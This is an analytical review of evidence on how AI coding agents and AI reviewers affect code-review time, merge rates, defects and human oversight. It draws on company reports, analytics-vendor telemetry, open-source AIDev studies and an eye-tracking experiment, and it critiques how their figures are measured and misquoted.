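The best evidence on escaped defects comes from a retrospective test that Anthropic reported in June. The company estimated that if its AI reviewer had checked every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that led to earlier incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai. Those bugs had got past whatever checks existed at the time. The test covers only faults serious enough to contribute to an incident.

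Anthropic doesn't report how long PRs wait for approval, how closely people read them, or the rate of escaped defects before or after it introduced the tool. In June, months after it began using the tool on nearly every PR, it was still calling human review a "new bottleneck".

### OpenAI's reviewer and its blind spots

OpenAI's account comes from Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They wrote it in December 2025 about the models of the time, so the exact numbers are probably out of date. The design choice behind them is still worth understanding. OpenAI deliberately built a reviewer that misses some bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer should make a comment only when its expected value is positive:

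value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take five hours to fix later, checking a comment takes half an hour, and the distraction and lost trust from a false alarm are equivalent to losing another hour. A comment with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 hours, so the reviewer should post it. With a 20% chance, the value is 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3 hours, so the reviewer should withhold it, even though one in five such comments would have identified a real bug. This is one reason to take seriously Trębacz and colleagues' warning that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

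Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that engineers found many comments worth acting on, but it doesn't show that the comments were right. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge whether a review comment is correct when they didn't write the code. Anthropic's figure of less than 1% has the same problem if engineers are checking findings about code that Claude wrote.

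The reviewer seems to do somewhat worse on code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It commented on 36% of the PRs that Codex wrote entirely. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written PRs. In a separate test on known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. Its performance on AI-written code also dropped faster when it had less computing power for reasoning. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless judge the reviewer "similarly effective" on both kinds of code. Their results on known bugs mildly suggest otherwise, although the bugs in the two sets may not have been equally hard to find.

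Trębacz and colleagues call the AI reviewer a support tool and say it should not replace careful judgment, but they do not specify which kinds of changes a person must read. OpenAI's customer guide, *Codex code review in GitHub*, describes "another" review pass, which suggests that someone else also reviews the code, but the guide does not require this. OpenAI also does not report approval time or the depth of human review. Its only statement about escaped defects is that fewer merged PRs later need bug fixes, and it gives no figure.

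### Companies reporting on their own tools

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the reviewers they describe. Anthropic published its 16% and 54% figures in a launch announcement for a product that costs $15 to $25 per review on average, and the OpenAI post ends by inviting readers to try Codex's reviewer. The complaint that human review has become a bottleneck also helps to sell an AI reviewer. Meta isn't selling RADAR in its paper, but the team that evaluated the system also deployed it. Results that are unfavorable to a company's own product, such as OpenAI's lower detection rate on Codex's code and the two-thirds of incident bugs that Claude would have missed, therefore deserve more weight.

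Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies like itself. This argument has considerable merit. Chen and Stratton studied firms with about a third more PRs, so their data can't show what happens to review when AI writes over 80% of merged code. That requires data from a company where AI already writes that much, even if its engineers are unusually skilled with the tools and have unusually good access to them.

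But this is a better argument for publishing more data than for accepting what the companies disclose now. The missing numbers should not be hard to produce. Anthropic advises customers to track the time to first review and to compare the defects they catch before merging with those that reach production, but its accounts of its own engineering include neither figure. The companies could also give outside researchers their review logs, as Jellyfish did for Chen and Stratton.

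## Figures from software-analytics companies

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI can each describe only their own engineers, while companies that sell analytics software collect telemetry from hundreds of customers. Articles about AI and code review often repeat these companies' percentages without saying what was compared. Many of the percentages come from three reports, two by Faros and one by LinearB. Both firms compete with Jellyfish.

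### Faros' two reports

Faros published *The AI Productivity Paradox* in July 2025, using data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Heavier AI use was associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged PRs, but also with 91% longer reviews, 154% larger PRs and 9% more bugs per developer. Faros explains in *Lab vs. Reality* that it tracked telemetry over time and looked for correlations between AI adoption and measures of speed and quality. Its summary of the results doesn't give a starting value for review time or specify whether the 91% is a mean or a median.

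Bowley points out in *New research shows AI-assisted coding isn’t moving delivery* that lead time and change failure rate stayed flat, and that Faros found no measurable effect at the company level. If reviews took nearly twice as long but lead time didn't change, either review was a small part of lead time or another stage got faster.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, Faros took the two quarters with the least AI use and the two with the most, and calculated how much each metric changed between them:

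| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Median wait for first review | +156.6% |
| PRs merged without any review, human or AI | +31.3% |
| Comments per PR | +25% |
| Lines per PR | +51.3% |
| PRs merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Incidents per PR | +242.7% |

Comparing each team with itself removes the effect of permanent differences between teams. But AI use rose almost everywhere in those two years, so a team's low-use quarters are mostly its early ones. The method is therefore close to a simple before-and-after comparison with no group of non-adopters.

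The review times come from work-management tools such as Jira, where a task typically stays in a column labeled "in review" until someone moves it. They measure elapsed time and depend on how carefully people update their boards. If a team used to drag finished tasks straight past that column and later began to use it properly, its recorded review time would rise sharply even if it reviewed code the same way as before.

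The median's percentage increase was also more than twice the average's, which is odd. Short reviews must have lengthened by a larger percentage than long ones. If the median went from 1 hour to 5.4 hours and the average from 20 hours to 60, the increases would be about the same as those Faros reports, and the typical review would still finish within a working day. Faros gives no hours, but a low starting point is plausible. In LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), the median time from a reviewer's first comment to merging is two hours or less at 60% of organizations.

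The 31.3% is an increase, not the share of PRs that nobody reviewed. Faros doesn't disclose the starting level, and it's unclear whether the increase is in the number of unreviewed PRs or in their share of all PRs. Suppose 10% of PRs went unreviewed before. If the share grew by 31.3%, it is now 13.1%. If the number of unreviewed PRs per developer grew by 31.3% while all merges grew by 16.2%, the share is now about 11.3%.

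Faros' incident figures don't match. Monthly incidents rose 57.9%. With about 16% more PRs, incidents per PR should have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36), but Faros reports 242.7%. The two figures may come from different companies, since Faros includes a metric if at least six companies supply it. Averaging percentages could also explain the gap. If one team goes from 1 incident per 1,000 PRs to 6 and another stays at 20, the average of their increases is 250%. But if both teams merge the same number of PRs, their combined rate rises by only 24%, from 21 incidents per 2,000 PRs to 26. Faros doesn't explain how it combined its teams' percentages. Its bug figures are more consistent. Bugs rose 54% per developer and 28.7% per PR, which implies about 20% more PRs per developer, close to the 16.2% that Faros measured.

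In the Faros report, comments became 25% more frequent and 22.7% longer, so each PR received about 53% more comment text (1.25 × 1.227 ≈ 1.53). PRs also became 51% larger, so comment text per line hardly changed. Faros also counts comments from AI reviewers, which went from reviewing no PRs in its earlier data to 25%. People therefore probably wrote less about each line than before, though multiplying averages gives only a rough estimate.

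Merged PRs rose 98% in Faros's 2025 report and 16.2% in its 2026 report. Faros attributes the smaller increase to a review bottleneck, but it also warns that the two reports use separate samples, so the difference may be due more to which customers were in each one. The increase in PR size also fell, from 154% to 51%, which a review bottleneck doesn't obviously explain.

### How 441% and 50% can both be right

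Chen and Stratton estimated that adopting agents made review 49% to 56% longer. Faros' median increase is about eight times as large, but the two studies differ in at least four ways.

Chen and Stratton's 49% is an average, so the closer match in Faros' data is the average increase of 199.6%. Comparing the two averages is enough to remove more than half of the gap.

They also subtracted the change at firms that had not yet adopted agents, which Faros did not do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average review time rises from 10 hours to 30 at adopters and from 10 hours to 20 at other firms. A before-and-after comparison of the adopters shows a rise of 200%, while a comparison with the other firms shows that adopters' reviews take 50% longer (30 ÷ 20 = 1.5). The two results would therefore agree if review time had doubled at firms without agents. That would be a very large background trend,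 so this adjustment probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The amount of AI use also differs. Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms, including some where few engineers used agents, whereas Faros compared each team's quarters of lightest AI use with its quarters of heaviest use. Finally, time in a Jira column is a different measure from time between submission and approval on GitHub.

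Jellyfish's data help show how much the method matters, because its own researchers and Chen and Stratton both studied its customers. *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation* (Arcolano, 2025) plots AI use against merged PRs per engineer for about 1,000 companies, with one point per company per week. Throughput was about twice as high at full AI use as at none. Chen and Stratton found that agents raised the number of PRs by 23% to 36%, and that assistants had no significant effect. The results differ partly because few firms jump from no use to full use. But much of the difference is probably because companies that were already fast, or were speeding up for other reasons, also used more AI. Faros' comparison can't rule out this second explanation either.

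An increase of around 50% is a better starting point for a forecast than 441%. The Faros figure is still a reason to suspect that heavy users fare worse than the average adopter.

### LinearB's three kinds of pull request

LinearB analyzed 8.1 million PRs from 4,800 teams in 42 countries. It separated PRs into those opened by autonomous agents, those that a person wrote with substantial AI help ("AI-assisted") and those written without it ("unassisted"):

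| 75th percentile | Agent | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reviewer | 17.6 h | 8.3 h | 3.4 h |
| Review time | 6.4 h | 3.2 h | 4.2 h |
| Lines changed | 293 | 408 | 157 |

These figures are 75th percentiles, not means or medians, so about a quarter of agent PRs waited longer than 17.6 hours. Dividing the waits in the first row gives the widely quoted ratio of about 5.3.

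The other ratio in circulation, 4.6, appears on LinearB's download page for the same report, just above a caption that gives 5.3. The page doesn't explain the difference. LinearB also advertises there that reviewers finish AI PRs "2x faster" once they start, which the report's figures contradict. Compared with unassisted PRs, agent PRs took longer to review, and AI-assisted PRs took only 23% less time.

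LinearB compared different PRs, not the same teams before and after adopting AI. The 5.3 ratio therefore shows how reviewers treat an agent's PR relative to a colleague's, but not how much AI slowed review overall. Waits could have grown or shrunk for all PRs without changing the ratio. Reviewers who take colleagues' PRs first and leave an agent's until the next day may also be setting sensible priorities.

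AI-assisted PRs were the largest and had the shortest reviews. LinearB suggests that reviewers may be skimming them, and one engineering leader in its survey complained of "rubber stamping". The reviews could also be shorter because AI-assisted PRs modify less old code, which may make them easier to check. Another possible factor is the time spent waiting for PR authors to reply, which LinearB includes because it measures review time until merging.

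That definition matters even more for agents. PRs that never merge have no review time, so the 6.4 hours presumably describe only the minority of agent PRs that merged. LinearB found that 32.7% of agent PRs merged within 30 days, against 84.4% of manual ones. LinearB notes that people often ignore agent PRs because agents often work on low-priority tasks and many of their PRs have no human owner to answer comments and push for approval, so reviewers did not necessarily reject the PRs that went unmerged.

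LinearB's monthly chart of merge rates covers January to September 2025, so the 32.7% probably describes the agents of that year. LinearB's *The AI engineering productivity gap* (2026) covers 2.7 million PRs at 253 organizations from February to May 2026. The merge rate for agent PRs that put an organization in the top 10% rose from 71% in the earlier data to 79% in the newer data. But the threshold for the top 30% fell from 61% to 58%, and for the top 60% from 42% to 37%. The samples differ, so these small declines may not reflect a real change. Still, the data don't show that better agents have solved the problem for the typical organization.

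### What happens when people quote the numbers

In *The PR Review Bottleneck*, Nijat wrongly attributes a 91% increase in review time to LinearB's report on 8.1 million PRs, which contains no such figure. The 91% matches Faros' 2025 study, which had a different sample and compared teams as their AI use grew. The mistake makes the result look much stronger because it attaches a correlation from 1,255 teams to a data set with almost four times as many teams.

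LinearB's own staff also misquote the report. In *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, Pearson (2026) describes the 75th-percentile wait for agent PRs as an average. He also writes that reviewers finish "AI-generated" PRs in 194 minutes, but that figure is for AI-assisted PRs, and agent PRs took 382 minutes. These errors lead readers to believe that reviewers put off agents' work and then rush it, which the report's figures don't show.

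The 32.7% merge rate has been similarly misapplied. Lines, in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, applies it to AI-assisted PRs. But in *Elite AI-driven engineering teams double PR output while others stall*, LinearB's chief technology officer, Yishai Beeri, tells Zigler that the merge rate drops by only two or three percentage points when a person writes code with AI but stays in charge of it, and that the rate of around 30% is for fully autonomous agents. Anyone who takes the headline literally would wrongly conclude that most AI-assisted code never ships.

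In *Engineering benchmarks and research*, LinearB says that writers citing its figures should state the percentile and keep manual, AI-assisted and agent PRs separate, since merging them produces "a figure describing none of them". The summary at the top of the same page breaks the second rule by describing AI PRs as merging 32.7% of the time and being 2.6 times larger than manual ones. The merge rate is for agent PRs, which were about 1.9 times larger than manual ones, while the 2.6 ratio is for AI-assisted PRs.

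Writers also misreport Faros' figures. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that the defect rate per developer went "from 9% to 54%", but both numbers are increases in bugs per developer, from two separate samples. Osmani also says that the average review time roughly doubled, when it rose 199.6%, which means that it tripled. Hyrax (2026) wrongly defines Faros' "code churn", which rose 861%, as lines that developers rewrote within two weeks. Faros divided the lines deleted in a quarter by the lines added, so deleting ten-year-old code also raises the figure.

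### Jellyfish, DX and CircleCI

Arcolano reported in a talk that the median time from first commit to merge was 24% shorter at full AI use than at none. This is good news about delivery and seems to contradict Faros, but the measure includes coding time, so it provides little information about review. The total can fall even if review gets slower. In an invented example, a change takes 20 hours to code and 10 hours to get through review. If coding falls to 8 hours with AI and review rises to 15, the total drops by 23%, from 30 hours to 23, although review takes 50% longer.

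Vendors' figures for PR size show how much depends on the comparison:

| Source | Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Faros, 2025 | Teams as AI use rose | 154% |
| Faros, 2026 | Each team's low-use and high-use quarters | 51% |
| LinearB | AI-assisted and unassisted PRs, 75th percentile | 160% |
| Jellyfish | Companies at full AI use and at none | 18% |
| DX | All customers, over four quarters | nearly 100% |

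Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports a rise from 74.8 to 88.4 added lines per PR along a trend line. This is an average over all of a company's PRs, including those that people wrote without AI, which probably explains part of the gap with LinearB. People may also choose AI for bigger jobs, in which case AI-assisted PRs would be larger even if AI added no lines to any job. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in PR size after firms adopted agents. PRs have probably grown, but AI may account for much less of the growth than the larger figures suggest.

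DX, another analytics vendor, has data from more than 500 organizations. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* reports that complexity-weighted PR throughput rose 37% over four quarters and that developers rated review turnaround as worse. DX no longer compares adopters with non-adopters because, Reock writes, over 90% of developers use AI and there is no control group left. PR size nearly doubled across the industry that year, but without a control group DX can't separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed. Other vendors will increasingly face the same problem.

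CircleCI runs a service that builds and tests code automatically. According to O'Reilly, it analyzed 28 million automated runs and found that throughput rose 59%, while throughput on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Much of the extra activity therefore took place on side branches and never reached the main branch. Slow review could cause this, but CircleCI's figures don't measure review, and the cause could also be failing tests, abandoned experiments or agents that run the tests repeatedly for each change.

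Jellyfish has the most direct figures on oversight. In its August 2026 report, which covers 99 million PRs at more than 1,300 companies, AI tools were the only reviewers of 0.7% of merged PRs at the median company and at least 3.5% at the leading ones. PRs merged without any review don't count toward these shares, so the total share that no human reviewed is higher.

Vendors disagree widely about how much agents contribute. Faros put agents' share of PRs at under 1% in its March 2026 analysis, and LinearB put it at under 5% even for its top 10% of organizations between February and May. Jellyfish reported 48% for "top adopters" in both July, when it counted only PRs that agents opened, and August, when it also counted PRs containing an agent's commits. The broader August definition therefore doesn't explain the gap, but Jellyfish's top adopters may be a much smaller group than LinearB's top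 10%. Until vendors define these groups in the same way, the 48% is a poor guide to agents' share of all code.

### Where competitors agree

These companies have the largest samples available, and academic researchers such as Chen and Stratton depend on them. Osmani argues that the vendors' findings are credible because organizations with competing interests keep getting the same results. This is a fair point about the volume of code, since Faros, LinearB, Jellyfish and DX all report larger PRs and more merged PRs as AI use grows. Faros and DX also find slower review, one from task trackers and the other from surveys.

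The vendors compete, but they also share a sales pitch, which weakens competition as a safeguard against bias. A company that believes AI has created a hidden bottleneck has a reason to buy software to find it. LinearB recommends AI code review, which it sells, and Faros recommends better controls on coding agents, which fits its own platform. Jellyfish has a different incentive, since it worked with people at OpenAI on its early analysis of AI and throughput, and its results are generally more favorable to AI. Agreement among vendors also can't show what happens at firms that don't pay for analytics.

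The vendors disagree on whether defects rise or fall with AI use. Faros reports many more bugs and incidents. DX found that change failure rates changed by up to 3 percentage points in either direction, against a benchmark of 4%. Arcolano found no significant relationship between AI use and either bug tickets or reverts. In July 2026, Jellyfish reported revert rates 4% to 8% higher at companies with more AI use than at those with the least, a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. But throughput was 67% higher in the group with the most AI use, so its engineers would have had roughly 75% to 80% more reverted PRs each (1.67 × 1.04 to 1.08).

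## Pull requests written by agents in open-source projects

The analytics companies keep their customers' data private, so outsiders can't check their figures. Open-source projects review code in public, so anyone can see on GitHub who opened a PR, what reviewers wrote and when it merged. Researchers have used these records to compare agents' PRs with people's, mostly through one shared data set called AIDev. Their results differ a good deal depending on which projects they include and which review activity they count.

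### How researchers find agents' pull requests

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 PRs from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A search can find these PRs by the traces the agents leave. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), Codex and Cursor put their work on branches whose names begin with "codex/" or "cursor/", Devin posts from its own bot account, and Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author. If a developer renames the branch or deletes the line, the PR looks human. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked AIDev's sample of human PRs and removed 1,044, almost a sixth of the sample, because bots or agents had opened them.

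AIDev includes comments, reviews and code changes for only 33,596 of the agents' PRs, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users who like a project). Codex wrote 21,799 of these PRs, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so any average over this subset mostly reflects Codex. The PRs date from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the acceptance rates below are probably out of date.

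Many of the projects have nobody available to review, and an unreviewed PR in a one-person project isn't a lapse. The full data set covers 116,211 projects but only 72,189 developers, which suggests that a large share are personal projects. Projects that have attracted some users can also be small. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 projects that had adopted Cursor and had at least 10 stars. The median project had three contributors, and a quarter had at most one.

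Codex, Cursor and Claude Code also open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them. Even if that developer reads every line before merging, GitHub shows the pull request as merged by its author without review.

### Faster merges, lower acceptance

Two studies report acceptance and speed for each agent. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper covers 7,122 agent PRs in projects with more than 500 stars and about 6,600 human PRs from the same projects. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers the larger subset but has no human PRs for comparison.

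| Author | Merged (over 500 stars) | Median time to merge | Merged (over 100 stars) | Median time to merge or closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 h | – | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 h | 82.6% | 0.02 h |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 h | 53.8% | 8.9 h |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 h | 43.0% | 13.0 h |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 h | 65.2% | 0.9 h |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 h | 59.0% | 2.0 h |

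In the more popular projects, every agent had a lower acceptance rate than people. Only Codex's PRs merged clearly faster than people's, with a medium effect size. Copilot's merged more slowly, Devin's advantage was negligible, and the differences for Cursor and Claude Code were not significant. The common claim that agents' PRs merge faster therefore holds mainly for Codex. Codex also raises the overall acceptance rate in the larger subset. By Watanabe and colleagues' rates, about 71% of all agent PRs merged, but only 51% of those from the other four agents.

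A low acceptance rate can reflect undecided PRs as well as rejected ones. When Li and colleagues collected their data, about 30% of Copilot's PRs were still open, compared with 7% of people's. Among PRs that had merged or closed, Copilot's acceptance rate was 54% and people's was 83%. Excluding open PRs narrows the gap from 39 percentage points to 28.

Codex's PRs could merge as quickly as they do even if reviewers trusted them less, because time to merge leaves out every PR that failed, and many of those that merged never went to a reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers launch 100 agent PRs. They merge 50 themselves after a minute and send 50 to a reviewer, who merges 20 after ten hours and rejects 30. They also write 100 PRs by hand, merge 20 themselves after a minute and send 80 to the reviewer, who merges 60 after four hours and rejects 20. The median time to merge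 is one minute for the agent PRs and four hours for the human PRs, and the acceptance rates are 70% and 80%. But among the PRs sent to the reviewer, the agents' took longer to merge and only 40% were accepted, compared with 75% of people's.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests (PRs) were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Within the same projects, 9.6% of agent PRs and 2.9% of human PRs were merged in under two minutes with no recorded review or comment. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitter merged 77.5% of merged agent PRs, compared with 57.6% of merged human PRs, and warns that an agent might both write and merge code. However, the submitter is probably usually a developer merging an agent's work, because most merged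 agent PRs come from tools that use the developer's own account.

Self-merging is a better-supported explanation than trivial changes. Documentation did make up 21.3% of Codex's PRs and only 7.8% of people's in Li and colleagues' sample, and people accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation PRs. But Russo found that agent and human PRs in the same projects touched a median of three files each, and that agents' PRs changed somewhat more lines.

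The choice of projects also affects the results. Russo estimates that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent PRs stay open lies between projects, after accounting for the agent, task type and change size. For waits of several hours, the typical wait in a project one standard deviation slower than average is 2.8 times as long as in an average project for agent PRs, and 2.2 times as long for human PRs. A sample with more one-person projects would make agents look faster even if the agents were the same.

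An earlier study, *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (Collante, Abedu and colleagues, 2025), found faster resolution even without self-reviewed PRs. It used 25,473 PRs collected in May 2024, all with at least two people involved in the review. PRs whose participants had consulted a GPT model took a median of 9 hours to resolve, compared with 23 hours for the rest. These participants were asking a chatbot for help, so the result doesn't carry over to agents that write whole PRs. The study also included only PRs that mentioned GPT, and many in the "non-assisted" group mentioned it because developers were building it into a product. That work may take longer to review than the code improvements and bug fixes for which people typically consulted GPT.

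### How much human review agents' work receives

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Only AI tools reviewed another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

These figures probably understate human involvement. Duma and colleagues seem to have counted only general discussion comments. Their total of 39,122 equals the number of such comments in AIDev, which stores formal reviews and comments on specific lines separately. Watanabe and colleagues included all three kinds and found human comments on 7,408 PRs, or 22%. The share of PRs that a person looked at may be higher, because they discarded 13,781 blank records, some of which were probably approvals without comments. However, some of the human comments could come from the developer who launched the agent.

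The definition of review affects the results even more for human PRs than for agent PRs. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper, which apparently counted formal reviews, found no review on 75.3% of human PRs. Duma and colleagues, who apparently counted discussion comments, found none on 34.5% of nearly the same PRs. Both papers found that agent PRs were more likely than human PRs to get some kind of review, if reviews by bots count, but the gap was about 17 percentage points in Li and colleagues' data and only 6 in Duma and colleagues'.

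The comparison within shared projects is more informative because project size affects both groups. Duma and colleagues had 9,616 agent PRs and 5,574 human PRs from the same projects:

| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people reviewed | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments giving commands to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

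People took part about equally often in agents' and humans' PRs, but many of their comments on agents' PRs were instructions to the agent, such as "fix the failing test". This was the largest difference that Duma and colleagues found, with a Cramér's V of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. When commands to agents and other tools are excluded, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent PR and 0.74 per human PR, or roughly 40% fewer on agent PRs. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), so not all of the comments involve judging code.

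The shared projects are also among the more popular ones. In the rest of the subset, people took part in only about 10% of agent PRs. The 61.4% figure therefore comes in large part from smaller projects, where review may have been rare before agents arrived.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 278,790 discussions attached to specific lines of code in 300 projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Discussions that a person started about an agent's code had 11.8% more comments than those about human code. The average for human code was 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one comment for every five discussions. Reviewers asked fewer questions to understand agents' code (17% of opening comments, compared with 31% for human code) and more often made a suggestion without a question or a criticism (32.6%, compared with 11.7%). This fits Duma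 and colleagues' finding that people give agents instructions.

In one 16-turn exchange, the agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. The reviewer spent time finding out what the agent could do. Only 6,519 of the discussions concern agent code. Zhong and colleagues also identified agents by their accounts, so they would count work that Codex submitted from a developer's account as human, which could hide part of the difference between agent and human code.

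Zhong and colleagues also compared people and AI tools as reviewers. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people, or about 14,500 from each group. They didn't adopt the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions, but they may have ignored many of those without much effort, since at least 85% of the discussions that AI reviewers started ended without a reply.

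### Who absorbs the extra reviewing

When AI helps more people contribute, the extra review may fall on a few experienced developers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, then a coding assistant. The preview officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, for a year before and a year after the launch.

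After the preview began, core contributors (the quarter of contributors with the most prior commits) reviewed 6.5% more PRs and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more PRs. PRs also needed 2.4% more commits after submission, which suggests slightly worse first drafts.

The shift in reviewing is plausible but small. Xu and colleagues put it at about 10 extra reviews a year for each core contributor, on top of 166. At the 40 minutes per change estimated earlier for Google, that is about seven hours a year. That extra time can't account for the drop of 164 commits a year per core contributor, so the title's claim that a heavier maintenance burden reduced their productivity needs other evidence. In the main model, the extra rise in reviewing among core contributors is also significant only at the 10% level. Xu and colleagues couldn't see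 who used Copilot, so anything else that affected Python and JavaScript projects differently from Java and C++ projects could have contributed.

### A short burst of speed and more complex code

He, Miller and colleagues estimated how adopting Cursor affected projects. They dated adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and used difference-in-differences to compare 806 adopters with 1,380 matched projects that never adopted it. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

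Most of the extra complexity came from having more code. With the size of the codebase and other trends held constant, Cursor was associated with about 9% more complexity. He, Miller and colleagues estimate that complexity slows later work but would have to triple to cancel Cursor's effect on output. They think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using the tool.

Reviewers at Microsoft already found understanding a change the hardest part of reviewing, and more complex code presumably makes that harder. If so, each change could take longer to review even after the number of changes had returned to normal, though the study doesn't measure review.

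### What volunteer projects can tell us about firms

The volunteers who maintain open-source projects have no duty to review anything. They can close a stranger's PR unread or leave it open forever, and both lower the acceptance rate. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 PRs inspected by hand, warns that rejections may reflect a project's workflow or unrecorded decisions rather than a failure by the agent. Maintainers can also discourage submissions. Xu and colleagues cite cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, which in January 2026 ended its rewards for reporting security flaws after a flood of AI-generated reports. A firm can't easily refuse its own employees' work, so it has to find reviewers, let the queue grow or lower its standards.

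Outsiders started few of the agent PRs in AIDev, though. In the projects where Russo compared agents with people, outsiders started only 3.7% of agent PRs, while owners and members started at least 43.8%. The projects resemble firms in this respect, since colleagues submit most of the code in firms, but their rules differ. Only 7 of 316 projects had a written policy on AI contributions in force when an agent PR arrived.

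Open-source reviews are public and carry the reviewer's name, so concern for reputation may discourage careless approvals. It may also discourage people from admitting that they don't understand a change. None of these studies tests either effect.

He, Miller and colleagues expect firms to differ in two other ways. Managers may keep people using a tool that volunteers would abandon, so a rise in output could last longer than two months. Mandatory review and dedicated testers may also catch problems that accumulate in volunteer projects. Xu and colleagues' sample is probably closest to a firm, because Microsoft owns the projects and its employees were among the main users of the preview. However, the sample covers only an early assistant.

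Comparisons within the same project are therefore more likely to hold at firms than overall levels are. Reviewers at a company may well give an agent more instructions than a colleague, but there is no reason to expect 61% of the company's agent PRs to go unreviewed. Merge times are the least likely to hold. In LinearB's commercial data, agents' PRs waited about five times as long for a reviewer as unassisted ones, whereas Codex's PRs on GitHub typically merged or closed in about a minute. Much of that speed comes from self-merging, which many firms rule out by requiring a second person's approval.

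## Controlled experiments on reviewers and on AI review tools

In the open-source projects that Duma and colleagues compared, people wrote roughly 40% fewer comments on agents' pull requests than on those written by humans. The code also differed, so reviewers may have looked less closely or may have had less to say. An experiment can separate these explanations by showing everyone the same code and changing only what they believe about its author. Researchers can also plant faults in the code, so they know how many there are to find. Companies almost never know this about their own code.

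Telemetry can't settle how carefully people check AI-written code, or whether an AI reviewer saves them time without letting more faults through. Experiments can address both questions, but so far they have produced better data on time than on faults.

### The same code with and without an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. In two of the files, labels attributed one or two passages to a made-up AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and quoted its supposed prompt. The researchers rotated the labels so that each passage was labeled for some participants but not others. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

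Participants looked at labeled passages for longer. A label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages. Labels didn't change how far participants' eyes jumped across the code. Shorter jumps would have suggested line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough.

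That conclusion relies heavily on one proxy. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have helped reviewers find bugs. It is also unclear whether suspicion of AI caused the delay. The label highlighted the passage and supplied a prompt, which 14 participants used in their review, some by going back and forth between it and the code. A passage credited to a colleague might have taken just as long to review if it had come with a highlighted description.

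In interviews, 20 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code. Of the other 12, those who distrusted AI said they checked the logic more carefully, while those who trusted it said they focused on style and consistency. One test manager, who expected fewer logic errors from AI than from people, reported paying little attention to code labeled as AI-written unless there was time to spare. Eye tracking showed that this person actually spent more time on the labeled passages, so reviewers' own accounts of how they treat AI-written code may be unreliable.

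Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found. Their experiment therefore provides evidence that an AI label increases review time, but no evidence on whether it affects fault detection.

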